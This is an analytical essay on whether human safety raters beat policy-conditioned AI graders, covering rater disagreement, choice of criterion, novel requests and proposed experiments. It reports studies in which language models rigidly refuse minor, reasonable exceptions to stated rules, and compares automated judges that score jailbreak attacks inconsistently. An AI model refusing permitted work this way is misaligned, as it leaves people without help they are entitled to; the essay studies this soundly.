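Suppose one psychiatrist gives 5 to a reply that only directs a suicidal user to emergency services, and 1 to a reply that keeps him talking. Another psychiatrist gives the opposite scores. Both replies average 3, so a reward model trained on the averages learns to score them equally, though neither psychiatrist considers them equally good.

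The study does not rule out the other view. A developer can remove a constant difference in strictness by subtracting each rater's average score. Such a difference could also explain why agreement on one of the eight qualities was worse than chance, since the statistic falls below zero if one rater is always much harsher than another. The interviews suggest the psychiatrists differed in more than strictness, but people can usually give a coherent reason for a verdict once they have reached it, as Meehl's colleagues did at case conferences. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is.

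A more direct test would be to show each rater some of the same replies again a few weeks later. Disagreement that comes from raters changing their own ratings is noise. But if two raters disagree about a reply and both repeat their original ratings, they see it differently, and someone has to decide whose view the chatbot should follow.

### Thirty-three disagreements

Some disagreements arise because a rater has misapplied the instructions, rather than from noise or differing values. Gupta and Tanwisuth looked for such cases in their own labels. An automated judge had sorted millions of responses into six types, including compliance, refusal, asking for clarification, and "safe help", meaning limited assistance or a safe alternative when full compliance would be unsafe. To check the judge, one person practised on 30 responses and then sorted 105 others from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5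 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the person nor the judge saw the user's request.

They agreed on 72 responses (68.6%, a kappa of 0.56). Of the 33 disagreements, 22 were responses that the person had called safe help. The judge had called 15 of these compliance, six refusal and one clarification. Gupta and Tanwisuth then compared all 33 with the rubric and found mistakes on both sides:

- In seven of the 15 responses that the judge called compliance, the model had given information without declining anything, which the rubric doesn't count as safe help. The person had been too generous.
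- In five others, the model had openly declined part of the request and offered something else, such as a summary in place of a long book excerpt. The judge had missed this.
- In the remaining three, the model had rejected a harmful premise and explained the facts. Nobody could say which label was right without seeing the request.
- The six refusals and the clarification contained specific alternatives or support resources, so the rubric favoured the person.

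The person also applied one rare category too broadly four times, and both sides made errors in the last seven cases. Going by the paper's descriptions, the rubric supports the person in about 15 of the 33 cases and goes against the person in about 13. The other five are mixed, undecidable, or wrong on both sides. The 31% disagreement therefore doesn't measure the judge's error rate or how often a human noticed something the machine had missed.

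The analysis is small and involves one rater, and the labels describe types of response, not how harmful a response is. Gupta and Tanwisuth did the comparison afterwards with help from an AI system, so it isn't an independent second rating. They didn't correct any of the original labels. The rubric was also unclear in places. One version of the judge's instructions had a different rule from the others for responses that refuse and then do what the user asked.

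### Looking for something like a re-arrest

Parole researchers could wait a year and count re-arrests. An arrest isn't proof of an offence, but neither the psychiatrist nor the actuarial table determines whether it happens. A safety rater almost never learns the outcome, because the user reads the reply and leaves. Jafari and colleagues point out that in mental health the consequences take months or years to appear. Without outcomes, there are also no recorded frequencies, which Recht's derivation requires.

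Researchers therefore need a stand-in for the outcome, and they often choose one without saying so. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five included their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on their automated judge to determine what counted as harm.

Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies to harmful requests. The share rated harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. All eight agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them harmless. The first author had labelled 48 replies as successful attacks, and 39 of those were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed. One judge's ratings showed Llama-2 as easier to attack than Llama-3, another's showed the opposite, and the human labels showed little difference between the two models.

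Some judges assessed whether the model had followed the instruction, and others whether the result could hurt anyone. When a user requested fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, and two treated it as parody. Other disagreements came from errors, such as a tool flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Human labels can also be wrong, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. They found that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about a country she knows little about.

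Three stand-ins are available, and each gives one side an advantage before the comparison starts.

#### Labels derived from a policy

The first option is to define the right verdict as the one the written policy requires. OpenAI's researchers did this when they labelled 518 answers by hand, and the F1 comparison between rule-based rewards and human ratings relied on the same definition. It is the right choice for testing whether a grader follows a policy.

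Checking ratings against the policy can't show whether raters improve on it. If the policy defines the right answer, there are no real exceptions for a rater to catch, and every override counts as a mistake. A rater who wants to help the parent of a toddler locked in a hot car is marked wrong, just as a careless rater would be. Raters can still be more accurate than a grader that misreads the policy, but not more accurate than the policy itself.

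Researchers can bias the test further by dropping awkward cases. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes a commercial tool that turns a written policy into test prompts and then scores chatbots' replies. Contreras removed 24 of the 250 prompts because the tool had scored replies to them inconsistently. One person who couldn't see the tool's verdicts then agreed with it on 93% of 226 replies. The discarded prompts included one from a user who had found a lump and wanted to know whether to worry, and another from a user who asked how to make self-inflicted cuts heal faster. A thoughtful rater might be worth having for such requests, but the 93% covers only prompts on which the tool was already consistent.

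#### Expert panels

A panel of doctors, lawyers or security specialists can judge answers that the policy gets wrong. But panels use clinical judgment, so checking ratings against a panel's verdicts favours raters who think as the panel does.

Suppose a panel is wrong about 20 of 100 answers. A human rater with a similar background is wrong about 15, all of them among the panel's 20, so she agrees with the panel on 95. A grader is wrong about only five, but its errors are unrelated to the panel's, so it agrees with the panel on about 77. The less accurate rater scores 18 points higher on agreement with the panel. An American panel might approve of the US hotline number for the same reason that the annotators did. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models of judges did best against objective criteria and less well against another person's opinion, which fits this pattern.

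A second problem is that when panel members disagree, the result can depend on who is on the panel. Among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, one put safety first and another valued engagement. A strict rater would score better against the first, and a rater who favours long supportive replies would score better against the second. Expertise in treating patients also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

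#### Observed harm

The closest equivalent to a re-arrest would be the actual injuries, frauds or crimes that followed from an answer. But a developer can observe these only for answers the chatbot gave. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a safe dose and the user guesses wrongly and overdoses, no record connects the overdose to the refusal. Bail judges have the reverse problem, because they never learn how the people they detained would have behaved. Judging raters by observed harm therefore makes the rater who refuses more look better. Unless the policy is unusually strict, that will often be a person who considers only harm.

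Checking ratings against reported harms also favours raters who care about the harms that leave a record. An insulting reply may upset thousands of users without producing a report. Serious harms are rare, too. If ten of 100,000 answers lead to serious harm and the developer hears about a fifth of them, it has only two cases for comparing its raters.

A developer can check some consequences without waiting for someone to be harmed. A tester can run malicious code on an isolated computer, and a pharmacist can look up whether a dose is dangerous. Although these checks don't show what users did with an answer, they show what it could do, and neither the rater nor the grader controls the result.

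### A comparison that would be fair to both

Meehl's two conditions are a good start. The human rater and the grader should both see the whole conversation, and neither should have practised on the test cases. If the criterion is which reply the chatbot should send, both should also be asked that question. A rater asked to pick the less harmful reply would be at a disadvantage, like Einhorn's pathologists, who rated the severity of a disease while his formulas predicted survival.

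The cases should include awkward ones in known proportions. If 2% of real requests are exceptional, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 exceptions, which is too few to learn much from. Researchers could add several hundred unusual requests and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in real use. They should keep requests that the grader judged inconsistently or that no clause in the policy covers.

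To establish a criterion, the developer would need a panel that includes neither the raters nor the people who wrote the policy. Specialists would first settle whatever can be checked, such as whether the code runs or the dose is safe. A larger and more varied group would then decide which reply the chatbot should send, without seeing the policy or anybody's verdict. Their votes should not be merged into a single answer. If the panel splits six to four, a verdict that matches the majority could lose 0.4 points and the opposite verdict 0.6. If the panel is unanimous, the penalties would be 0 and 1. Nobody would then lose much for taking the minority side of an open question.

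Panellists may still share blind spots with the human raters. To limit this, the people who wrote the policy could review every case in which the panel departed from it, without being told which verdict was the panel's, and say whether they would now change the policy's answer. If they would, the case was a real exception or a mistake in the policy. If they wouldn't, the panel probably disagrees with them about values, and the developer should report such cases separately.

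The number of judgments should also match, so a majority vote of five raters should be compared with a majority vote of five runs of the grader. The raters and the grader should also judge some cases twice, to measure how consistent they are.

Finally, the scoring should separate skill from strictness. Gupta and Tanwisuth used two measures from signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how well people or machines pick out a signal:

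$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of unsafe answers that a rater flags, and $F$ is the share of safe answers she flags. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher $d'$ means she is better at telling unsafe answers from safe ones, and a lower $c$ means she flags more readily.

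Suppose a person flags 90% of unsafe answers and 20% of safe ones, while a grader flags 80% and 10%. Which of them makes fewer mistakes depends on how many answers are unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 are unsafe, the person makes 190 mistakes and the grader 110. If 800 are unsafe, the person makes 120 and the grader 180. But $d'$ is 2.12 for both, so they are equally good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. Only $c$ differs, at −0.22 for the person and 0.22 for the grader, and the developer could get the person's results from the grader by lowering the score at which it flags an answer.

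## Whether human raters add value mainly on novel requests

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it produces a single score. Suppose a grader does slightly better than raters on the 98% of requests that are ordinary, and the raters do much better on the other 2%. The grader could still score higher overall, and a developer who then stopped using raters would lose them on the only requests where they did better than the grader.

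Some companies already divide work on this assumption. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the risks in new product features. Meta replied that it would automate only "low-risk decisions" and rely on people for "novel or complex issues", in the wording quoted by Burleigh (2025), in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*. These reviews concern product features, but the same reasoning could apply to ratings of chatbot answers. It needs four premises:

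1. On requests that the policy's authors foresaw, a policy-conditioned grader does at least as well as a human rater.
2. On novel requests, the policy gives no verdict or a wrong one.
3. Raters recognise such requests.
4. Their verdicts on these requests are better than the grader's.

If the first premise fails, raters are worth having on ordinary requests too. The other three premises must all hold for the same request for a rater to improve the verdict on it. If the policy fails on half of all novel requests, raters recognise 60% of those failures, and they give a better verdict than the grader in half of the cases they recognise, they would improve the verdict on 15 of every 100 novel requests. The net gain would be smaller if they made other verdicts worse.

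### Requests the policy foresaw

The best evidence on the first premise comes from social media, where companies have long had people and machines apply the same rules. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared language models with the moderation service of Bluesky, a social network. The models agreed with the service on whether a post was rude about as often as human moderators agreed with one another (84% to 91% of cases, compared with 83% to 92%).

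*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a labelling system that more closely resembles a policy-conditioned grader. Specialists review the policy description given to the language model and label the test cases. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the human reviewers', and its F1 score was within 0.5%. This result is slightly weaker than doing at least as well as the reviewers. A majority vote of three model runs closed most, but not all, of the gap with a single human reviewer.

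Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. But *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while accuracy in some languages falls.

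Averages can hide weak categories too. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested specialised safety models on content governed by Instagram's rules. The average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and only 0.273 for people misrepresenting their identity, although the rules cover both. *GSPR* (2025) examined 80 wrong verdicts from a model that reasons about a written policy. The model misread the policy in 20, was too cautious in 17, and gave a label that contradicted its own reasoning in 10. A careful person could catch many such mistakes, all of which can occur on familiar requests.

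The first premise is roughly right on average, but it isn't safe to assume for any particular category. These studies scored everyone against the policy or the decisions of the moderators who enforce it, so they don't test the policy itself.

### Four kinds of novelty

The second premise is too broad, because a policy can work well on a request that its authors never imagined. How often it fails depends on what is new about the request.

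Sometimes the category of request is familiar and only a fact is new. When the man with liver failure asked about paracetamol, for example, the clause on standard doses gave a bad verdict. But if another user asks for the dose and mentions that he has just adopted a greyhound, the standard answer is fine, even though the policy's writers never considered that fact either. Most unforeseen facts, like this one, don't change the right answer.

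A request can also be of a new kind. Suppose a user pastes in 200 text messages from his late mother and asks the chatbot to reply as she would, and the policy has no clause on imitating the dead. The second premise is true here, since the policy gives no verdict. But a rater's verdict may not be worth much, because she probably doesn't know how such conversations affect grieving people.

Familiar parts can also combine into something new. A user might ask for a letter in the style of a bank, then for the questions banks use to confirm a customer's identity, then for the hours when local retirement homes hold social mornings. The policy allows each request, but together they look like preparation for fraud. A person who reads the whole conversation might see this, though machines may be better at it. Meta (2026) describes a case in which someone logged in to an account from an unexpected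 place, changed the password and then edited the profile. Meta says each change would look harmless to a human reviewer, but its AI system recognised a takeover. This is a single example chosen by the company, but it shows that people aren't the only ones who can spot such combinations.

Finally, a request can become harmful after a policy is written, for instance when drug dealers adopt a new code word. Raters may hear about the word even if it came into use after a language model's training ended. Yet Meta plans to have AI systems handle areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams, and to keep people for the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Its statement about product reviews assigned novel cases to people, but its moderation plan assigns one important kind of novel case to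 AI systems and divides the work by how much is at stake.

A grader can handle a change in the rules more easily than a change in the world, provided that it works from the written policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image-checking models under one of five levels of policy and tested them under all five. Models trained under an extreme policy did much worse under the others. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written policies to a safety model's training data raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test based on similar policies but barely changed its scores on two other tests. A developer who updates the policy document can't assume that a grader has stopped applying what it learned before.

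### What the grader does when the policy gives no answer

An obvious objection to the second premise is that a language model may be able to grade requests the policy doesn't cover. Its training data includes a great deal about drugs, fraud and grief, and it will usually return some verdict.

*LPG* (2026) tested how graders respond when parts of a policy are deleted. Without any policy, three graders mostly defaulted to calling everything safe. When only the clause that an unsafe example violated was deleted, a grader that went purely by the text should have changed its verdict to safe. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict for 64% of the examples, and for 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to check text against policies, changed its verdict for only 36%, and evidently relied on other clauses or its own training for the rest.

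The researchers counted those verdicts as errors because the content was permitted without the clause. The same habit makes a grader unfaithful to a policy when the omission is deliberate, but it helps a developer who left the clause out by mistake. All these models are small, so a leading model might follow the text more strictly or fill gaps more sensibly.

Safety models can also recognise kinds of harm for which they had no labelled training examples. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four risk topics from a model's training data and then tested the model on them. On three of the four, it did about as well as a model trained on everything. The removed topics were presumably quite similar to some that remained, so the result may not hold for requests that resemble fewer of the training topics, such as one to imitate somebody's dead mother.

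Different models fill gaps differently. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their own rules for 45 categories of harm. The answers were sorted by type, such as refusing everything, refusing with stated exceptions, or also taking the request's framing into account. All four models had the same type of rule in only five categories. GPT-4.1's stated rules were sensitive to framing in 71% of categories, while Llama-3.3's stated rule was to refuse everything in 80% of them.

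Mittal used DeepSeek-V3.1 for the sorting and describes it as external to the models tested, although it was one of the four. The models also often broke the rules they described, so the descriptions are poor evidence of how a model would grade. But their refusal rates for plainly harmful requests differed too, from only 56% for Llama-3.3 to 94% for o4-mini. A developer who leaves a gap for the grader to fill adopts the unwritten policy of whichever model is grading.

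The fourth premise therefore requires raters to judge harm better than the grader does, which is harder than improving on no judgment at all.

### Who notices that a request is new

Neither human raters nor safety models have shown that they can reliably tell which requests are new. In *ProGuard* (2025), researchers deleted half the categories from a list of harms and asked safety models whether each unsafe item belonged to a remaining category. Most models struggled. A model can therefore call a new harm unsafe but fail to report that the list doesn't cover it, so its confidence may not indicate that the harm is new.

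Human raters have a different problem, because a request can be new to the rater even though the policy covers it. Suppose the policy covers 500 rare kinds of request, each making up one request in 20,000. A rater who reads 100 requests a day meets each kind about once in 200 working days, so for months nearly all of these requests look new to her. Together they make up 2.5% of requests. If truly novel requests make up another 0.5%, then 10,000 requests contain 50 that are truly novel and 250 that only seem novel to her. If she flagged exactly those 300, only one flag in six would be right.

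A rater who checks whether any clause applies would catch gaps in the rules, but she would miss a case like the toddler in the hot car, where a clause applies and she would have to infer what its writers intended.

According to Allyn and Bond, Meta lets product teams decide whether to ask for human review of their own projects, rather than having someone independent decide. The teams fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision, though people review some projects, including those with new risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them on other things. A team in a hurry has a reason to decide that its project isn't novel. Meta says it audits the automated decisions.

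Meehl ended his 1954 book by asking why anyone should care that a clinician thinks "This one is different" if nobody has counted how often he is right in such cases. A developer could make the same count for raters by having them mark a request as novel before they give a verdict, then scoring the marked requests separately. If raters do no better than the grader on the marked requests, the developer can ignore their sense that a case is different.

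### When people bend a rule and models don't

The most direct evidence for the fourth premise concerns exceptions to simple limits. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave the same ten scenarios to 13 language models and 303 Americans recruited online. Each scenario stated a policy and described a case that broke it, at one of six levels of severity. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has asked you not to pay more than $10, and the shop charges between $10.01 and $25, depending on the level. Each person saw each scenario at only one level, so about 50 people judged each level.

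When the price was one cent over the limit, 92.3% of people bought the flour. When a family's income was one dollar above the threshold for welfare benefits, 79.1% approved the benefits. People refused more often when the violation was larger. For instance, 90.6% refused a delivery 15 miles outside the permitted radius, but 59.6% approved one a hundredth of a mile outside. The models refused nearly everything, whatever the size of the violation. Across the 60 combinations of scenario and level, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

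Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory barely helped. When told to consider consequences, GPT-4o still wouldn't buy the flour for $10.01, on the grounds that ignoring the friend's instructions might upset him. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and people's from 45.3 points to 40.6.

Training on people's decisions worked much better:

| Training | GPT-4o: average gap from people | Gemini 2.5 Flash: average gap from people |
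|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| People's yes or no answers | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
| People's answers with their reasons | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |
| Answers with reasons, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

GPT-4o learned from only 50 explanations per scenario, and Gemini from 303. The last row matters most for novel requests because it shows that a model trained on explanations about, say, grocery prices also moved closer to people on the nine scenarios it hadn't trained on. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned to refuse less, and concluded that they hadn't. Oddly, Gemini did better on unfamiliar scenarios than on those it had trained on, but the scenarios may have differed in difficulty.

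The study shows that these models were rigid, but it's much weaker evidence that the people were right. It scored the models on agreement with 303 laypeople, so a model that departed from them was wrong by definition. The experiment therefore couldn't have shown people making bad exceptions, which is what the bail judges mostly did. The people also disagreed among themselves. Two in five refused the delivery a hundredth of a mile outside the radius, so a single rater's verdict would have depended heavily on who the rater was.

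Few of the cases were novel, either. Anyone who sets a $10 limit knows that something might cost $10.01, and allowing an extra cent would still require a limit somewhere. In the scenario closest to a broken leg, a driver at a red light could help someone who had fainted further on, and 83.3% of people would have driven through. This was also one of the two scenarios in which the models were most flexible. In another scenario, a shop accepts returns only in "original condition", and the customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived. Of the participants, 72.7% would have processed the return, while models usually refused. One could call this an exception, but "original condition" can easily mean the condition in which the shirt arrived, and on that reading the models misapplied the policy.

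DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that professionals might keep closer to policies than laypeople do, but an experiment with judges suggests the opposite. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. Law students had behaved the same way, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like a judge, without success.

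If each judge saw one version, there were only about eight judges per version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its meaning is also open to dispute, because a defendant's likeability has no obvious bearing on whether a lower court applied the law correctly, and a safety rater who went easier on likeable users would be a liability. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described a second experiment, about which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and made some legal and factual errors, while the models were consistent and made none.

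Posner nevertheless thinks this strictness may be a weakness, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He thinks legal decisions also rest on judgment, experience and social context. He may be right, but the experiments can't confirm it, because nobody had an independent way to tell which departures from the law were wise.

In both studies, models made decisions themselves rather than grading another model's answers. The models are also at least a year old. The results make it plausible that a grader will apply a clause too literally in a novel case. They also suggest that a developer could reduce this problem by training the grader on people's explanations, so the raters' advantage would shrink once they had written a few dozen explanations.

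### What a rater knows that the grader doesn't

The better bail judges beat the algorithm because they used facts it lacked, such as a defendant's history of drug treatment. A safety rater reads the same conversation as the grader, so if she does better, she must bring other knowledge to it or weigh it differently.

A human rater could bring recent or local knowledge, such as a new code word for a drug, or that a threatening phrase is a song lyric teenagers in her town are quoting. Her general knowledge won't help as much. Any pharmacology textbook covers the danger of paracetamol to a failing liver, and a large language model will probably know it better than she does. If the grader still approves the answer, someone probably asked it only whether the answer complied with the dosage clause. Adding "and say if following the policy would endanger this user" to its instructions might fix that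 without any rater.

The other difficulty is the lack of feedback. People who judge cases learn little from experience even when similar cases recur and the outcomes eventually become known, and a new kind of request has no earlier cases to learn from. So a rater's years of experience are no reason to trust her verdict on such a request.

Sometimes a rater doesn't need experience with rating. Meehl's sociologist could rely on what everyone knows about broken legs, and a rater can rely on what everyone knows about small children in hot cars. The fourth premise is most plausible for requests like these, which are new to the rule but familiar to people. It's least plausible for requests that are new to everybody, like the one from the man who wants to hear from his late mother, because neither the rater nor the grader has an established class of cases to draw on.

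Many requests that companies would call novel belong to this second group. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that Meta's experts focus on "the most novel and high-impact challenges". There may be good reasons for a person to answer for such decisions, but the evidence doesn't support greater accuracy as one of them.

### Other places where people might matter more

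Human raters may add more value on familiar but ambiguous requests than on novel ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends that models handle easy cases quickly and people decide hard ones, which involve conflicting values, cultural context or unclear intent. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, likewise warns in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. All of these difficulties can arise in familiar requests.

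This account doesn't need raters to have a big advantage on ambiguous cases, because there are so many of them. Take 10,000 answers, with invented error rates:

| Kind of request | Answers | Grader's mistakes | Rater's mistakes | Mistakes avoided by using the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and clear | 8,800 | 176 (2%) | 264 (3%) | −88 |
| Foreseen but ambiguous | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 200 (20%) | 50 |
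| Novel | 200 | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) | 40 |

The rater's advantage is 20 points on novel requests and five on ambiguous ones, but she prevents more mistakes on ambiguous requests because those are more common. If a mistake on a novel request did twice as much harm as one on an ambiguous request, she would prevent more harm on the novel ones. Whether raters add value mainly on novel requests therefore depends on how common each kind of request is and how much harm the mistakes do, which a developer would have to measure.

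The weakness of this account is that people disagree most about ambiguous cases, so it's hard to say what the 20% means. Its supporters can reply that the aim is legitimacy rather than accuracy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* also gives legitimacy as the aim, with the model supplying reasons to help a human expert decide. Posner said of close calls that he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". On that view, people should decide hard cases even if they do no better than the model.

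On another account, people add value by noticing facts that the rule should include, and Meehl accepted that clinicians could do this. Suppose a safety rater notices that several users asking about sedatives had just mentioned a divorce. She may well be wrong to think the detail matters, but someone can check and, if she is right, add it to the policy.

A developer who wanted people for this purpose would be wrong to show them only novel requests. Suppose scammers start using an ordinary request, such as help writing a landlord's reference, and their share of such requests rises from 1% to 5%. No single request looks unusual, so the grader finds each one permitted and reports nothing. A person would have to read these requests regularly to have a chance of noticing the change. Machines can also notice such patterns, however. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) claims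 that one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

The remaining account is that people add value by setting the criterion. Meta says that its experts write the policies and validate the models' performance, and, according to The Decoder, its models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. If so, even the 13% improvement over people depends on people, who supplied the training data and presumably the labels that define an error. Nobody could detect that a grader had drifted without new labels, most of which would have to be for ordinary requests. Accuracy comparisons never count this contribution in people's favor, because the people who set the standard aren't among those compared. Setting the criterion also takes far fewer people than rating every answer, and they might be policy specialists rather than raters.

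### An experiment that would decide

These accounts predict different results, so a single experiment could test them. Researchers would collect human and machine verdicts on both foreseen and novel requests, then score all the verdicts blind.

The researchers would have to settle which requests are novel before anyone rated them. They could freeze the policy on a given date and collect requests from the following six months. The policy's authors would read each request, without seeing any answers or verdicts, and say whether they had anticipated such a case. They would also mark which of the four kinds of novelty it showed. The researchers would then need to divide the foreseen requests into clear and disputed ones. *The Gray Area* (2026) makes a similar division among Reddit comments, scoring language models separately on those that moderators disputed and those they didn't.

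Finding enough novel requests would take a lot of work. Suppose the raters and the grader both err on 10% of foreseen requests, while on novel ones the raters err on 20% and the grader on 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 430 foreseen and 430 novel requests. If 0.5% of all requests are novel, a random sample would need about 86,000 requests to include 430 novel ones. Testing each kind of novelty separately would take about four times as many.

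Researchers could make some novel requests artificially by deleting policy clauses, as in *LPG*. If they remove 15 of a policy's 60 clauses, requests under those 15 become gaps, and the deleted clauses show how the policy's writers would have wanted those requests handled. But most raters will have heard of these harms, and the grader's training data will have included them. This would test gaps left by mistake and reveal little about requests that are new to everybody.

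Four groups would judge every request. Some raters would give a holistic rating without seeing the policy, and others would read the policy and could override it with a stated reason. One model grader would have to apply the policy as written, and a second grader using the same model could depart from it with a stated reason. Without the second grader, better performance by the raters would be hard to interpret, because it might only reflect the first grader's instruction to apply the policy literally.

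The adjudicators shouldn't know who gave which verdict or whether the authors had called the request novel. They also shouldn't read the stated reasons, since the wording would often reveal which verdict was the machine's. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled each social media post independently, with good agreement (kappa = 0.813), and a third settled their disagreements. That procedure suits posts that either break a known rule or don't. For novel requests, the scoring should instead take the adjudicators' disagreements into account.

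| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Raters beat both graders on novel requests and on no others | The original claim |
| Raters beat the literal grader on novel requests but only match the one that may depart from the policy | Better instructions for the grader, with few raters |
| Raters gain most on disputed but foreseen requests | The account based on ambiguity |
| Raters win on requests new to the policy but familiar to people, and tie on the rest | A narrower version of the original claim |
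| Nobody wins, but adjudicators often reject the policy's verdict on foreseen requests | The account based on setting the criterion |

Before giving a verdict, each rater would also say whether she thought the policy's authors had foreseen the request. Comparing her answers with the authors' own would test the third premise, and scoring the cases she called unforeseen would be the check Meehl asked for.

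To test whether raters do better because they notice new facts, the researchers would write the most common reasons raters gave for their successful overrides into the policy, then run the literal grader on fresh requests. If raters still outperformed the grader, they would be contributing something nobody had written down. If they didn't, they would have been useful mainly in the first few weeks after each new kind of request appeared.

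## Ways to combine a rule with human exceptions

Even if raters beat the grader on some novel requests, a developer still needs a way to use their verdicts there without accepting their mistakes on thousands of ordinary requests. Meehl asked when people should use their heads instead of the formula, and either the rater or a rule has to decide that for each case. A rater who decides is using judgment about when to use judgment, which most of the bail judges did badly. If a rule decides, as with Meehl's "Stop" items, people will see only the kinds of exception that the rule can detect.

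### Using the rater's observation as one input

A developer can ask the rater narrow questions about the conversation and use a rule to turn her answers into a verdict, instead of asking her for an overall judgment. This approach follows Einhorn's study of pathologists, whose detailed ratings predicted survival although their overall impressions didn't.

*In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) argues that clinicians supply information that no frequency table can capture, but a mechanical rule should still make the decision. In one of its studies, models that used only clinicians' speculations performed well against statistical regression models. In the other, people's holistic predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgments.

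In safety rating, the question might be "Has the user mentioned anything that would make the standard answer dangerous for him?" The eager rater described earlier catches 80% of exceptions and wrongly overrides the rule on 5% of ordinary answers. If each yes reversed the verdict, the developer would lose a net 330 correct verdicts in every 10,000 answers, as before. If a yes is only one input, the rule can require a second condition before reversing the verdict. Suppose 100 of the 200 exceptions and 500 of the ordinary answers concern medicine, and she is as accurate on these as on the rest. She says yes to 80 of those exceptions and 25 of those ordinary answers, so a rule that acts on her yes only for medical questions gains a net 55 correct verdicts over the rule alone.

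To find out whether a rater's yes should count for more on medical questions, the developer needs answers whose correct verdicts are known, which brings back the problem of the criterion. The design also fails when no question covers the important fact. A broader question, such as "Is anything unusual here?", would catch more, but the rater would have to make most of the safety judgment to answer it. A rater who learns which reply produces the verdict she wants may also give that reply regardless of what the user said.

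### Overrides that a rater has to earn

An idea that goes back to Meehl's 1957 article is to let people override the rule only when they have a good record at their stated level of confidence. The rater says how sure she is, somebody later checks whether her override was right, and the developer counts the results for each level. The eager rater's 650 overrides might break down like this:

| Stated confidence | Overrides | Correct | Effect on correct verdicts |
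|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 120 | 100 | +80 |
| Fairly sure | 200 | 45 | −110 |
| A hunch | 330 | 15 | −300 |

If only the "certain" overrides counted, this rater would improve the ratings by 80 verdicts instead of making them worse by 330. The developer can use this rule without knowing why the rater is right when she is certain.

A proven record takes a while to build, though. Somebody who guesses at random will get at least 14 of 20 overrides right about 6% of the time, so if a developer tests 200 raters this way, about 12 could pass with no skill. As with a formula, the solution is to test the successful raters again on fresh cases. At 100 answers a day, the rater in the table would need 100 working days to produce her 120 "certain" overrides, and a panel would have to check them.

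A rater's record is also little evidence of how well she judges new kinds of request, which are the main reason for allowing overrides. Once she knows that she can override the rule only when she says she is "certain", she has a reason to say so more often. Her record would eventually show this, but only after some bad overrides had gone through.

### Sending selected cases to people

A developer can also use a rule to choose which answers go to a rater. The grader judges every answer, the rule flags the doubtful ones, and a rater makes the final decision on those. The rule might flag an answer because several graders disagree, one grader has low confidence, or the relevant clause is ambiguous.

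Suppose the signal flags 500 of the 10,000 answers, and 140 of the 200 exceptions are among them. The eager rater catches 112 of the 140 and wrongly overrides the rule on 18 of the 360 ordinary answers, a gain of 94 correct verdicts. She is exactly as good as she was when reviewing everything cost 330. All of the improvement comes from the flagging, so it disappears if the flagging is poor:

| Exceptions among the 500 flagged answers | Caught | Ordinary answers wrongly overridden | Effect on correct verdicts |
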